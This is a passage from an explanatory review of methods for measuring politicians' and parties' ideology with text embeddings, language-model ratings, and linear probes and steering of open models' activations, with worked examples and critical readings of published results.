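2. Remove differences in topic, for instance by averaging each author's texts on each topic separately and then giving every topic equal weight.
3. Choose a line through the averages and record where each author falls on it.

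The line can be the first principal component of the averages, or it can join two reference texts that the analyst regards as left-wing and right-wing. If the reference texts have embeddings l and r, the position of an author with average x is

position = (x − l) · (r − l) / ‖r − l‖²

This gives 0 for the left-wing reference text and 1 for the right-wing one.

In an invented example, three parties speak about welfare and defence. The first coordinate of each speech gives its topic (−5 for welfare, 5 for defence), and the second gives its stance (−1 for left-wing, 1 for right-wing).

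| Party | Speeches on welfare | Average of all speeches | Average with topics weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | 80% | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Right party | 20% | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| New party | 20% | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |

The new party takes the same side as the left party in every speech. But if the analyst skips the second step, the new party lies 6 from the left party and only 2 from the right party. With those two parties as references, its position is 0.9, almost at the right-wing end. The first principal component does no better, because it points within about 10 degrees of the topic coordinate. Weighting topics equally puts the new party at exactly the same position as the left party.

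Another way to remove the effect of topic is to subtract each topic's average embedding from the embedding of every text on that topic. The average should give each party equal weight. Otherwise, a party that writes most of the texts on a topic pulls the average towards itself and looks more moderate than it is.

### German manifestos and a voting-advice questionnaire

*Optimizing text representations to capture (dis)similarity between political parties* (Ceron, Blokker and Padó, 2022) tests whether embeddings can recover the distances between parties. The test uses Wahl-o-Mat, a German website that compares voters' answers on 38 policy issues with those of the parties. Each party officially answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". The distance between two parties depends on how much their answers differ, so it reflects their stances rather than how often they mention an issue. In 2021,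 the Greens and the Left were the closest pair, with a distance of 0.18.

The researchers calculated distances between the six main parties' 2021 manifestos in two ways. The first compares the parties' average embeddings within each of the codebook's broad policy areas. The second, twin matching, pairs each sentence with the most similar sentence in the other manifesto, then averages and rescales the similarities. The most similar sentence is usually on the same subject, so twin matching needs no topic labels.

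They also retrained a version of Sentence-BERT on manifestos from 2013 and 2017 in two ways. One moved the embeddings of sentences on the same policy area closer together, and the other did the same for sentences by the same party. The table shows the correlation between text distances and Wahl-o-Mat distances when they used all the sentences, before and after a normalisation called whitening.

| Encoder | Matched by policy area | Twin matching |
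|---|---|---|
| FastText word vectors | 0.27 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.41 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.31 → 0.53 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Retrained by policy area | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.16 → 0.52 |
| Retrained by party | 0.32 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.69 |

Whitening subtracts the average embedding from every sentence's embedding, then rotates and rescales the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Embeddings often share a large common component, which makes every cosine high. For example, sentences at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If their average is also the average of the whole collection, subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Across all the combinations tested, whitening raised the correlation by an average of 0.22. It needs no labels, but it enlarges directions that contain only noise as readily as those that carry stance.

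The highest correlation with the Wahl-o-Mat distances was 0.70, for the encoder retrained by party, with whitening and twin matching, on sentences that a classifier had identified as political claims. Style could account for part of this correlation if parties with similar politics also write alike. If they don't, an encoder that had only learned to recognise the six parties' house styles might push them all equally far apart, which wouldn't reproduce the Wahl-o-Mat distances.

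Six parties give only 15 distances, and 0.70 was the highest of 48 correlations from different combinations of encoder, matching and normalisation, so some of its lead is probably luck. The resulting clusters also grouped the Greens with the Social Democrats instead of the Left. In Golub and Padó's later experiments, retraining an encoder by party before training it to label sentences lowered its accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because an encoder can get better at separating parties while getting worse at recognising a left-wing sentence regardless of who wrote it.

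### Comparing parties within policy domains

A single distance between two parties doesn't show which issues they disagree on. In *Additive manifesto decomposition*, Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) grouped the codebook's categories for the 2021 German manifestos into 13 policy domains, such as immigration or market regulation. They put opposing categories, such as support for and criticism of the military, in the same domain. They measured the average cosine distance between two parties' sentences in each domain, then averaged these distances across domains with equal weight.

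When the domains came from human annotation, the first principal component of the party distances correlated with the left-right index based on the annotators' labels at between 0.84 and 0.94 for all four encoders. FastText, which only averages vectors for words and parts of words, had the highest correlation. Choosing which sentences to compare evidently mattered more than the quality of the encoder, though with only six parties a difference between 0.91 and 0.94 is not meaningful.

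When a classifier with 64.5 percent accuracy assigned the domains, the correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.79. Only the encoder retrained by policy area still had a statistically significant result. An analyst without annotated manifestos should therefore expect these lower correlations.

The arrangement of the parties differed by domain. On immigration and on the military, the main axis correlated above 0.85 with the left-right index. On foreign relations and the European Union, the correlation was 0.47, and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was far from all the other parties. On education and technology, the correlation was only 0.38 in absolute value, and the AfD and the Left were close together. These arrangements fit what is known about German politics, but the researchers had no independent measure of party distances within each domain.

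### Tweets and manifestos

Politicians' tweets are shorter and more allusive than manifestos, and nobody has sorted them by policy domain. In *Toeing the Party Line*, Maurer, Ceron and colleagues (2024) used hashtags in place of policy domains. They retrained an encoder to give similar embeddings to tweets that share a hashtag, measured the average cosine distance between two parties' tweets under each hashtag, and averaged over hashtags. They compared the results with distances between the parties' manifestos.

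| Encoder, with distances matched by hashtag | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT without retraining | −0.46 | 0.37 |
| Retrained on manifestos by policy area | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Retrained on manifestos by party | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Retrained on tweets by hashtag | 0.80 | 0.82 |

When they used the last encoder but averaged over all pairs of tweets, regardless of hashtag, the correlation was only 0.35 in both years. Matching tweets by topic raised the correlation from weak to strong, with the same vectors.

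The manifesto distances are based on how often each party's manifesto mentions each of the codebook's 143 categories. Some categories include a stance, but many record only a subject, so two parties can look close because they emphasise the same subjects. Hashtag training also teaches an encoder about subjects, apart from the occasional slogan such as "#nonazis". The correlation of 0.80 could therefore partly reflect similar agendas, which would not have raised the correlation with the Wahl-o-Mat benchmark.

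The average cosine distance between two parties' tweets also depends on how varied each party's tweets are. For vectors of length one, the distance equals 1 minus the dot product of the two parties' average vectors, and a party's average gets shorter as its tweets vary more. Suppose the averages of three parties point in the same direction and have lengths of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The first two parties are 0.36 apart, but each is 0.60 from the third, which looks like an outlier only because its tweets are more varied.

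The method needs a lot of text. Correlations approached 0.8 with about 200,000 tweets but fell below 0.5 in several single months. In one of these months, April 2021, a hashtag about a COVID-19 law was 8.5 times as frequent as usual. When Maurer and colleagues plotted individual politicians, members of the same party tended to lie near each other, but the parties didn't form clearly separate clusters.

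### Party embeddings from a century of speeches

A model can learn a vector for each party directly, instead of averaging finished text embeddings. *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora* (Rheault and Cochrane, 2019) does this with speeches from the United States, Britain and Canada. The model predicts each word in a speech from the average of the vectors for the speaker's party and for up to 20 words on either side. Training adjusts the party's vector to improve the predictions, so the vector comes to represent how that party's wording differs from other parties' in similar contexts.

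Each party gets a separate vector of 200 numbers for every Congress or parliament, so its position can change over time. Additional vectors for each Congress account for changes in vocabulary that affect both American parties. The first principal component of the party vectors is the left-right scale. The table shows its correlation with other measures of the parties' positions.

| Benchmark | US House | US Senate | Canada | Britain |
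|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes (DW-NOMINATE) | 0.92 | 0.92 | not used | not used |
| Expert surveys | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Standard manifesto index | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Weighted manifesto index | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The American expert surveys provide only six data points, two parties at three dates, so the figure of 0.98 shows little beyond the party divide. The results for Canada and Britain are more informative because those countries have more parties. The weighted manifesto index also includes earlier elections, so it changes slowly, and the party vectors may too.

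Rheault and Cochrane also report that, for the House, their scale puts two party positions in the same order as DW-NOMINATE 85.7 percent of the time. The comparison covers two parties in 48 Congresses, so about half of all pairs consist of one Democratic and one Republican position. A scale that matched DW-NOMINATE on all of these pairs and ordered the rest at random would reach 75 percent. Even if Rheault and Cochrane's scale matched DW-NOMINATE on every cross-party pair, it must also have matched it on at least 71 percent of the pairs within a party. It therefore captures some of each party's movement over time as well as the gap between the parties.

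The evidence is weaker for individual senators. A version of the model with a vector for each senator in the 114th Congress produced positions that had a correlation of 0.88 with DW-NOMINATE and ordered 80.8 percent of pairs correctly. By the same calculation, it ordered at least 62 percent of same-party pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the model placed some Republicans among the Democrats and so must have ordered some cross-party pairs incorrectly.

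### When the main axis isn't ideology

The first principal component of the parties' or politicians' vectors may not be ideology. When Rheault and Cochrane fitted Wordfish, the word-count method, to House speeches from 1873 to 2016, its scale mainly separated the language of the late nineteenth century from that of recent decades. They compared the scale with votes for 1921 to 2016 and found a correlation of −0.03. When Wordfish was fitted to only the five most recent Congresses, the correlation was 0.83.

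Party embeddings avoided this problem, but their second components show what else affects political speech. In the United States, the second component separated the South from the North. In Canada, it separated the secessionist Bloc Québécois from parties that support the federation. In Britain, it separated the governing party from the opposition, even though the model included a variable for cabinet membership. That variable probably missed part of the difference, because a governing party's ordinary members also defend ministers' decisions. If Britain's parties had been closer ideologically, the first component might have separated government from opposition.

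*Mapping the Political Discourse in the Brazilian Chamber of Deputies* (2026) averages the embeddings of all of each deputy's speeches and clusters the averages. It found signs that some deputies' speeches follow a regional agenda, so deputies from the same state may be clustered together regardless of their politics.

A change of government is a good opportunity to detect a government axis. In this invented example, the analyst has assumed that higher scores are further right:

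| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Left party | −2 (opposition) | 1 (government) |
| Right party | 3 (government) | 0 (opposition) |

It is more likely that being in government adds 3 to a party's score than that the parties swapped sides overnight. If we subtract this effect, the left party stays at −2 and the right party at 0. This correction assumes that office affects both parties equally and that neither changed its position. If one party governs throughout the period, the analyst can't separate ideology from office, just as removing the outlet's effect from partisan news would also remove the politics. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) studies the overlap itself, examining whether a classifier's mistakes about a speaker's party reflect coalition and opposition roles.

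Several other checks are easy to run. An analyst can correlate the scale with year, chamber, region, text length and the share of each topic, then refit it within each period or chamber to see whether the parties keep their order. Reading the words nearest each end also helps. In the House, the words near the right-hand end of Rheault and Cochrane's first component included "bureaucracy" and "free enterprise", but also "wheat", "Nebraska" and "Missouri River". Those near the left-hand end included "civil rights" and "decent housing", but also "Brooklyn". The axis is plausibly ideological, with some geography mixed in.

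Fixing the ends of the axis in advance doesn't remove the need for these checks. In *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, Parschan (2026) ran 17 scaling methods on German and American manifestos, speeches and tweets. One of them, Latent Semantic Scaling, builds its axis from lists of seed words for each side. Using the same manifestos, it placed the AfD on the far right when the seeds were the German words for "left" and "right", but on the far left when the seed list was derived by a common statistical method. With two other lists, it placed nearly all the parties near the centre.

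Parschan also varied the settings of every method, in 5,537 attempted runs. For 13 of the 17 methods, including party embeddings, the choice of settings explained less than 10 percent of the remaining variation in scores. But this figure counts only shifts that move all the parties in the same direction and leave the gaps between them unchanged. Changes in the order of the parties count as leftover variation, so a low figure is only mildly reassuring. Among the methods that showed almost no sensitivity to settings by this measure, left and right came out reversed in 19 to 53 percent of runs. An analyst who averages several runs has to make them point the same way first, or the positions will cancel out.

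### Asking a language model

A language model can also judge a text directly, so researchers don't have to find an ideological direction among embeddings. In Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego's asking-and-averaging method, the model rates each sentence or tweet on a stated scale, or answers "NA" if it isn't relevant. The average rating is the author's position. Because the average excludes irrelevant sentences, a party that rarely mentions the economy can still receive a strongly right-wing economic score, whereas the Manifesto Project's formula would pull it towards zero. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) applies the same approach to environmental positions in the 2024 European elections, using a panel of language models.

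*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats several of Le Mens and Gallego's tests. One of them uses European Parliament speeches, in several languages, about a proposal on coal subsidies. GPT-4o's positions for the speeches had a correlation of 0.93 with human judgments, compared with 0.81 for JEV, the system the paper compares with language models. There were only 36 speeches, and because they all concerned the same proposal, they lacked most of the variation in topic that misleads embeddings.

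Language models don't always beat trained encoders. Golub and Padó gave Olmo 3, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, the same manifesto sentences to label. Without training examples, Olmo 3 reached rank correlations of 0.67 on the left-right scale and 0.53 on the cultural scale, well below the 0.88 and 0.83 of the best encoder trained to label sentences on each scale. They tried only one simple prompt, and a larger model would probably do better. But the encoders had an advantage, since they had learned the codebook's own definition of left and right from over a million sentences.

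Another approach is to ask which of two politicians or texts is further right. The analyst then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the answers into positions:

P(i judged further right than j) = σ(λᵢ − λⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, and λ is a position. If the model picks one politician over another in three comparisons out of four, the best estimate of the gap between them is log 3, or about 1.1. Comparisons avoid numerical scales, which a model may use inconsistently. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and 100 politicians form 4,950 of them.

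Patrick Wu and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 by asking ChatGPT to compare US senators by name. The resulting scale correlated strongly with DW-NOMINATE, which is estimated from votes, but avoided the error that protest votes cause in such estimates. A later version relies more on what politicians wrote, because the model first extracts what each text says about a chosen concept and then compares the results.

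Burnham's Semantic Scaling uses a language model only to classify stances. It agreed with DW-NOMINATE more closely than the senator embeddings did (0.95 versus 0.88), but the two figures cover different chambers and Congresses.

### Reading the text or recalling the politician

A language model's training data includes a great deal about well-known politicians. When a prompt asks it to compare two senators by name alone, it can only draw on that training. If the prompt also includes a speech, the answer may depend on both the speech and the name. Agreement with DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on roll-call votes, can't show which one the model used, because information about a senator's reputation also helps it match those votes.

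Changing the name attached to a speech would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the senator's reputation. A model that used only the text would give the speech the same score whichever senator was named. Suppose instead that a model gives the speech a score of 1 when the prompt attributes it to a senator with a reputation of 2, and −1 when the prompt attributes it to a senator with a reputation of −2. The name alone moved the score by 2, and the reputations differ by 4, so reputation has a weight of one half in the model's answer.

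Deleting names is a weaker safeguard, since a speech may still mention the speaker's state, a bill they sponsored or a slogan they made famous. Asking-and-averaging and Semantic Scaling both leave fewer clues because they rate one sentence at a time. Trained encoders need the same check, because if a manifesto repeats its party's name, an encoder can easily predict the party's usual position from the name without learning anything from its policies.

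Recall can help a researcher who needs approximate positions for a hundred senators, because it draws on what the model has absorbed from journalists and activists. But it is misleading when the researcher wants to know whether a politician has changed, since a reputation can persist after the politician's views change. Recall also makes accuracy on famous politicians a poor guide to accuracy on a newly elected councillor or a participant in a consultation, about whom the model may have no information.

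## Predicting ideology from the inside of a language model

Researchers can record an open language model's activations, the millions of numbers it computes while producing an answer, and train a linear probe to predict ideology from them without asking the model for a judgment. The predictions of such probes match the vote-based scores of American politicians at least as well as methods that use speeches and tweets. But most studies of these probes give the model little except the politician's name, so the predictions depend on what the model learned about that politician in training, just as much as the answers to a prompt that compares two senators by name.

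### How activations differ from a text embedding

An encoder turns a text into a single vector, and its training adjusts the distances between those vectors. Training a generating model mainly improves its predictions of the next token. The model has a separate vector for every token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of a feed-forward network

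An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. Meta's 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A researcher probing it must choose among 1,024 heads, each with an activation of 128 numbers, or among the residual streams at 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers. The activations also depend on the prompt, so a senator's name produces different ones in a request for a speech than in a spelling exercise.

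This training is not designed to put people who agree close together. Studies of activations therefore test readout, meaning whether a simple model can recover ideology from the vector, and provide little evidence about raw distance.

### One probe per attention head

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, which each have 7 billion parameters. They wrote one prompt for each of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including delegates, replacements and the president. Each prompt asks for a statement by the named politician and supplies the first words of the answer, "In 2019, [NAME] said that". The probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generates the statement, so it has access to the politician's name and the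 model's associations with it, but not to anything the politician said.

For each attention head, a separate ridge regression predicts the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. It chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is the score of politician i, xᵢ is the head's activation, and λ, set to 1, penalises large weights. The penalty limits overfitting, since each regression has 128 weights and only 276 politicians to learn from. Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half the politicians, predicted the scores of the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two rank correlations.

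The best head reached a correlation of 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes in Llama-2 and Mistral and slightly better in Vicuna (0.872).

With about a thousand heads to choose from, one of them might predict almost any label by luck. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so luck doesn't explain the original result. The correlation probably stayed above zero because picking the best head favours lucky ones. But shuffling all the scores also breaks their link with party, so this check can't show whether the probes detect anything besides party. Shuffling the scores only within each party would keep that link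 while breaking any link with differences between members of the same party.

Another check has the same limitation. The researchers replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the order of the politicians, and the best heads still reached about 0.55. But the scrambled scores can still differ by party. If a typical Democrat scored −0.4 and a typical Republican 0.5, their new scores would be 0.76 and −0.96, so a probe that detected only party could still predict the scrambled scores fairly well.

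### What party alone would score

If two parties of equal size do not overlap, the party label alone has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the true positions. The three best heads all score slightly below that. If a score separates the parties perfectly, its overall rank correlation is 0.75 + 0.25r, where r is the average rank correlation within the parties, so r can be calculated from each result.

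| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Implied within-party correlation | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Average of 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Implied within-party correlation | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. The parties were close enough in size for the formula, but it also assumes that the probes separated them perfectly, which they may not have done. If Llama-2's best head put 2 percent of each party on the other party's side, its within-party correlation would have to be about 0.5 instead of 0.42 to produce the same total correlation.

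A within-party correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 would not be unusually low, since Tausanovitch and Warshaw found similar agreement between conventional measures of candidates' positions. The target scores also contain errors within parties. In this Congress, protest votes moved the scores of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies towards the centre, so a probe that correctly placed them on the left of their party would have a lower correlation with the target.

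Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within each party, even in their appendices, and neither do the later probing studies. Some studies that prompt models do report them. Patrick Wu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), found that ChatGPT's comparisons of senators correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein, in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023), asked a GPT model for senators' positions and found correlations of 0.83 in one party and 0.72 in the other.

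Language models can thus recall a good deal about differences within a party. The implied figures for the probes are lower, but the comparison is rough because the prompting studies used larger models, reported results for each party directly, and covered only senators, who are more famous than most House members.

Recall can also be weaker for some parties than for others. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), a language model predicted differences among Social Democrats less well than differences within other party blocs. It also placed the Social Democrats further right than their votes did.

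### Reversing the letters of a name

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the result comes from the name alone. As a control, Nourji prompted the model to reverse the characters in a politician's name and output only the reversed string. This task has nothing to do with politics, but the names, the DW-NOMINATE scores and the probing method stay the same. The table shows the rank correlation of the best head in each model, and results for earlier Congresses and the European Parliament.

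| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, political prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 116th Congress, reversing the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| 106th to 108th Congresses, political prompt | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, political prompt | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The probes still predicted ideology fairly well while the models processed a spelling exercise, so the name alone must trigger much of the information, such as the person's party or reputation. For comparison, a score that only separated the two parties, with 4 percent of members on the wrong side and a random order within each side, would reach 0.69.

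Some of the signal might come from the names themselves rather than from what the model has learned about the politicians. Names often indicate sex and ethnic background, which differ on average between the parties in Congress. Nourji recommends testing the names of people who aren't politicians. An analyst could apply the trained probe to invented names with the same mix of backgrounds and see whether it still assigned them to different sides.

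The political prompt raised the correlation by between 0.08 and 0.20. This may be simply because it identifies the name as an American politician's, which helps the model retrieve the right person. Neither prompt includes a speech, a vote or a quotation, so the model isn't reading anyone's opinions.

### News outlets and other countries

Kim and colleagues tested whether their probes had found a general liberal-conservative direction or only memorised DW-NOMINATE scores. They gave the models prompts naming 400 American news outlets and applied the 32 best probes without retraining them. They compared the results with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score outlets from left to right. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

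News outlets have no roll-call record, so memorised scores can't explain the transfer. The models must represent conservative politicians and conservative outlets in partly the same way. But well-known outlets have political reputations, as politicians do, and a direction that represented "associated with Republicans" could transfer just as well. A score that split the outlets correctly into a left half and a right half, but ordered them at random within each, would reach 0.75. The transfer is therefore weak evidence that the probes can tell a mildly conservative outlet from a strongly conservative one.

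The researchers also applied the probes to essays while the models were writing them. In the examples they show, the score moves left in passages about the benefits of immigration and right in passages about its problems. This suggests that the direction responds to arguments as well as names, though Kim and colleagues leave a systematic test for later work.

The direction transferred less well to political parties outside the United States. For 411 such parties, the Llama-2 probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.531 with left-right scores from the Manifesto Project. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.92 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weak or negative in some other countries. A single country has few parties, so its correlation can be high or low by chance.

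Nourji instead trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, whose scores were calculated from their own votes with the NOMINATE method. The correlations of 0.415 to 0.667 are well above chance but well below the American ones. A score that only placed each member in one half of the Parliament or the other could reach 0.415 with 22 percent of members misplaced, or 0.667 with 6 percent misplaced.

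The age of the data doesn't explain the gap, since probes for American politicians from the same years did nearly as well as those for the 116th Congress. European members may be less famous, much of the text about them isn't in English, and their left-right dimension may differ from the American one. Nourji's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The same heads tended to predict ideology well for both American and European politicians. When Nourji ranked all of a model's heads by how well they did so, the American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. The rankings for the political prompts correlated with the ranking for the spelling exercise at only 0.48 to 0.62. But a head's activation has many coordinates, so the same head can represent American and European ideology along different directions. Nourji didn't apply the American probes to European politicians,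 which would have tested whether the directions match.

Nourji takes the smaller overlap with the spelling exercise as a sign that political framing adds structure beyond recognising the name. But the political prompts share nearly all their wording, while the spelling prompt is worded quite differently. Some heads may just be good at retrieving facts about a named person in a sentence of that form. Predicting the politicians' ages from the same political prompts would test this. If the same heads predicted age best, their ranking would be weak evidence about ideology in particular.

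### A probe trained on tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a logistic regression predicted the author's party from the residual stream at the tweet's last token. Probes on the early layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time in cross-validation.

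When Tam asked the model to name the party of each tweet's author, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. If the probe's scores were normally distributed around the averages Tam reports, a cutoff halfway between them would classify about 84 percent correctly. The activations therefore appear to contain much more information about party than the model used in its answers, though a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

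Tam also tried the line that joins the average Republican activation to the average Democratic one. Along that line, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one only 71.5 percent of the time. Tam concludes that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the weak separation could also arise because tweets vary along that line for other reasons, such as topic. A trained probe can use a direction that avoids this variation, as linear concept erasure does, even if the parties differ in only one way. Whatever the cause, other scales that join the average vectors of two reference parties may have the same weakness.

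This design avoids the problem of probing only names, but it has others. Each member contributed hundreds of tweets on average, and Tam doesn't mention keeping each member's tweets together when splitting the data. The probe may therefore partly recognise authors by their slogans or home states. The labels also record only party, so the results can't show whether the probe separates a moderate Republican from a conservative one.

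Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), shows how style can affect the score. Tam gave the same model 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking steak. Its answers were balanced, but the prompts' average score was 0.169, more than twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080). To find out why, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list.

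About two thirds of the 0.169 score was a constant that came from the average of the congressional tweets used to train the autoencoder. The feature that contributed most of the remainder responded to numbered lists, cited sources and formal phrasing. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most, although the tweets covered many topics. A formal tone can therefore push the score to the right regardless of the text's content.

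### What steering shows

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction while the model generates text. Kim and colleagues replace each selected head's activation x with

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength. Positive values of α push towards the conservative end and negative values towards the liberal end.

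The three models wrote 1,134 statements on nine issues at various settings, and GPT-4o rated their political slant. On a sample of 21, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents. When at least 64 attention heads were changed, the correlation between the strength of the change (α) and slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. When α was above 30 or below −30, most of the text was incoherent.

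Steering also worked on a law and a strike that were too recent to be in Llama-2's training data, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470 across 21 essays each. The direction therefore works without training data on what each party said about an event. The essays on the law, which supports nuclear energy, favoured it under steering in either direction but gave environmental reasons at one end and national security reasons at the other.

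Intervening where a probe predicts ideology accurately doesn't always work. In Llama-2, attention heads in the later layers also predicted ideology, but changing them had almost no effect on slant (a correlation of −0.022, compared with 0.540 for earlier layers). The later heads may carry information that the model doesn't use to set the slant, or a change so close to the output may leave too few layers to act on it.

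Successful steering is good evidence that a direction affects the politics of generated text. It can't show that the direction places individuals accurately, because a direction that encoded only party affiliation would also move text to the left or right.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same kind of direction affects other tasks, and extended the work in a thesis with the same main title (2026). In one task, Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 labelled 240 political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. Steering Llama-2 to the left made it label more of them conservative, as if the centre had moved. With 32 heads changed, the correlation between steering strength (α) and the average label was −0.97 for Llama-2 and −0.99 for Qwen-2.5. These correlations use only one average per strength, so they show how steady the shift was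 but not how large. For Llama-3.1, the correlation was −0.55 with 32 heads but positive at the other four settings.

The models' votes were much harder to steer. They chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at every steering strength when they were told to answer as a liberal. Their answers as a conservative were erratic, and steering Llama-2 to the right even made it more likely to vote for Biden. When the models had to rewrite statements neutrally in a third task, steering to the left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while strong steering to the right produced incoherent text.

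Zhang concluded in 2025 that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. The thesis puts more weight on the successful transfers and argues for a shared dimension that combines a politician's identity, party and ideology. Part of its evidence comes from applying the direction to images in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes pictures as well as text. Scores for portraits of members of Congress correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54, and scores for images the members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, correlated at 0.58. But the model may have recognised some of the faces, and Zhang acknowledges that this design can't separate ideology from party and recognition.

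Tam steered Llama 3.1 along the direction learned from tweets, using 150 prompts. The model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" when pushed to the left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. Results were less orderly on other prompts. For example, the model opposed repealing Obamacare when pushed in either direction, but cited different authorities. Tam presents examples and recurring patterns but doesn't report the share of prompts for which the output moved in the expected direction.

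In the follow-up, Tam pushed along single features instead of the whole direction. The base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, then wrote partisan text, but the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. The partisan score moved by the same amount in both because the shift follows directly from the added vector. A change in the score therefore doesn't prove that the model's output has changed. The single features also moved the score at most an eighth as far as a push of the same size along the whole direction, which may explain why they didn't make the Instruct model's text partisan when the stronger steering did.

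### More than one political direction

A single direction can't represent somebody who favours both redistribution and strict social controls. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, looked for four directions in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Dimension | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
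| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

The researchers had GPT-4o write comments from opposing sides on each of 970 news headlines, which produced about 10,000 statements. They then trained linear probes to tell the sides apart on each dimension. In Llama3-8B, the probes' best accuracy on held-out statements was 98.7 percent for economic issues, 99.1 for diplomatic, 91.6 for civil and 96.5 for society. In the smallest model from the same family, their best accuracy ranged from 86.8 to 96.5 percent.

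Hu and colleagues also compared the directions with each other. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing position, and civil authority, a right-wing position, had a cosine similarity of 0.85. At layer 28, it was −0.17. They used the same method at both layers, so the change must come from the model's later processing, although they credit their method with separating the two.

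These cosines also come from a method that takes the first principal component of the differences between paired statements. This method classified statements much less accurately than the linear probes did, so its directions at layer 8 may reflect something other than politics, such as a difference in phrasing that the pairs share.

The four specialised probes generalised better to statements from other sources than one trained on a general left-right label, so splitting the issues seems to help. But the dimensions come from an online political quiz, and GPT-4o wrote the original statements after being told which values to support. The accuracy shows that the models can distinguish these positions when GPT-4o states them clearly. It doesn't show that people's views vary along these four dimensions, which would require data on which views the same people hold.

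In a country with several parties, an analyst could also give each party its own direction instead of placing them all on one line. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) trains a probe for each party to recognise statements attributed to that party, then uses the probe to find directions inside the model that make the party's name more or less likely in the output. This avoids assuming a fixed order of parties, but the probes still learn to identify parties, not how members of the same party differ.

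### Larger and newer models

The text models in these probing studies have at most 8 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether the correlations or the effect of names would be similar in much larger models. Outside researchers can't record the activations of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They could probe larger open models but would need a lot of storage, since Tam's experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model took up about 7 terabytes.

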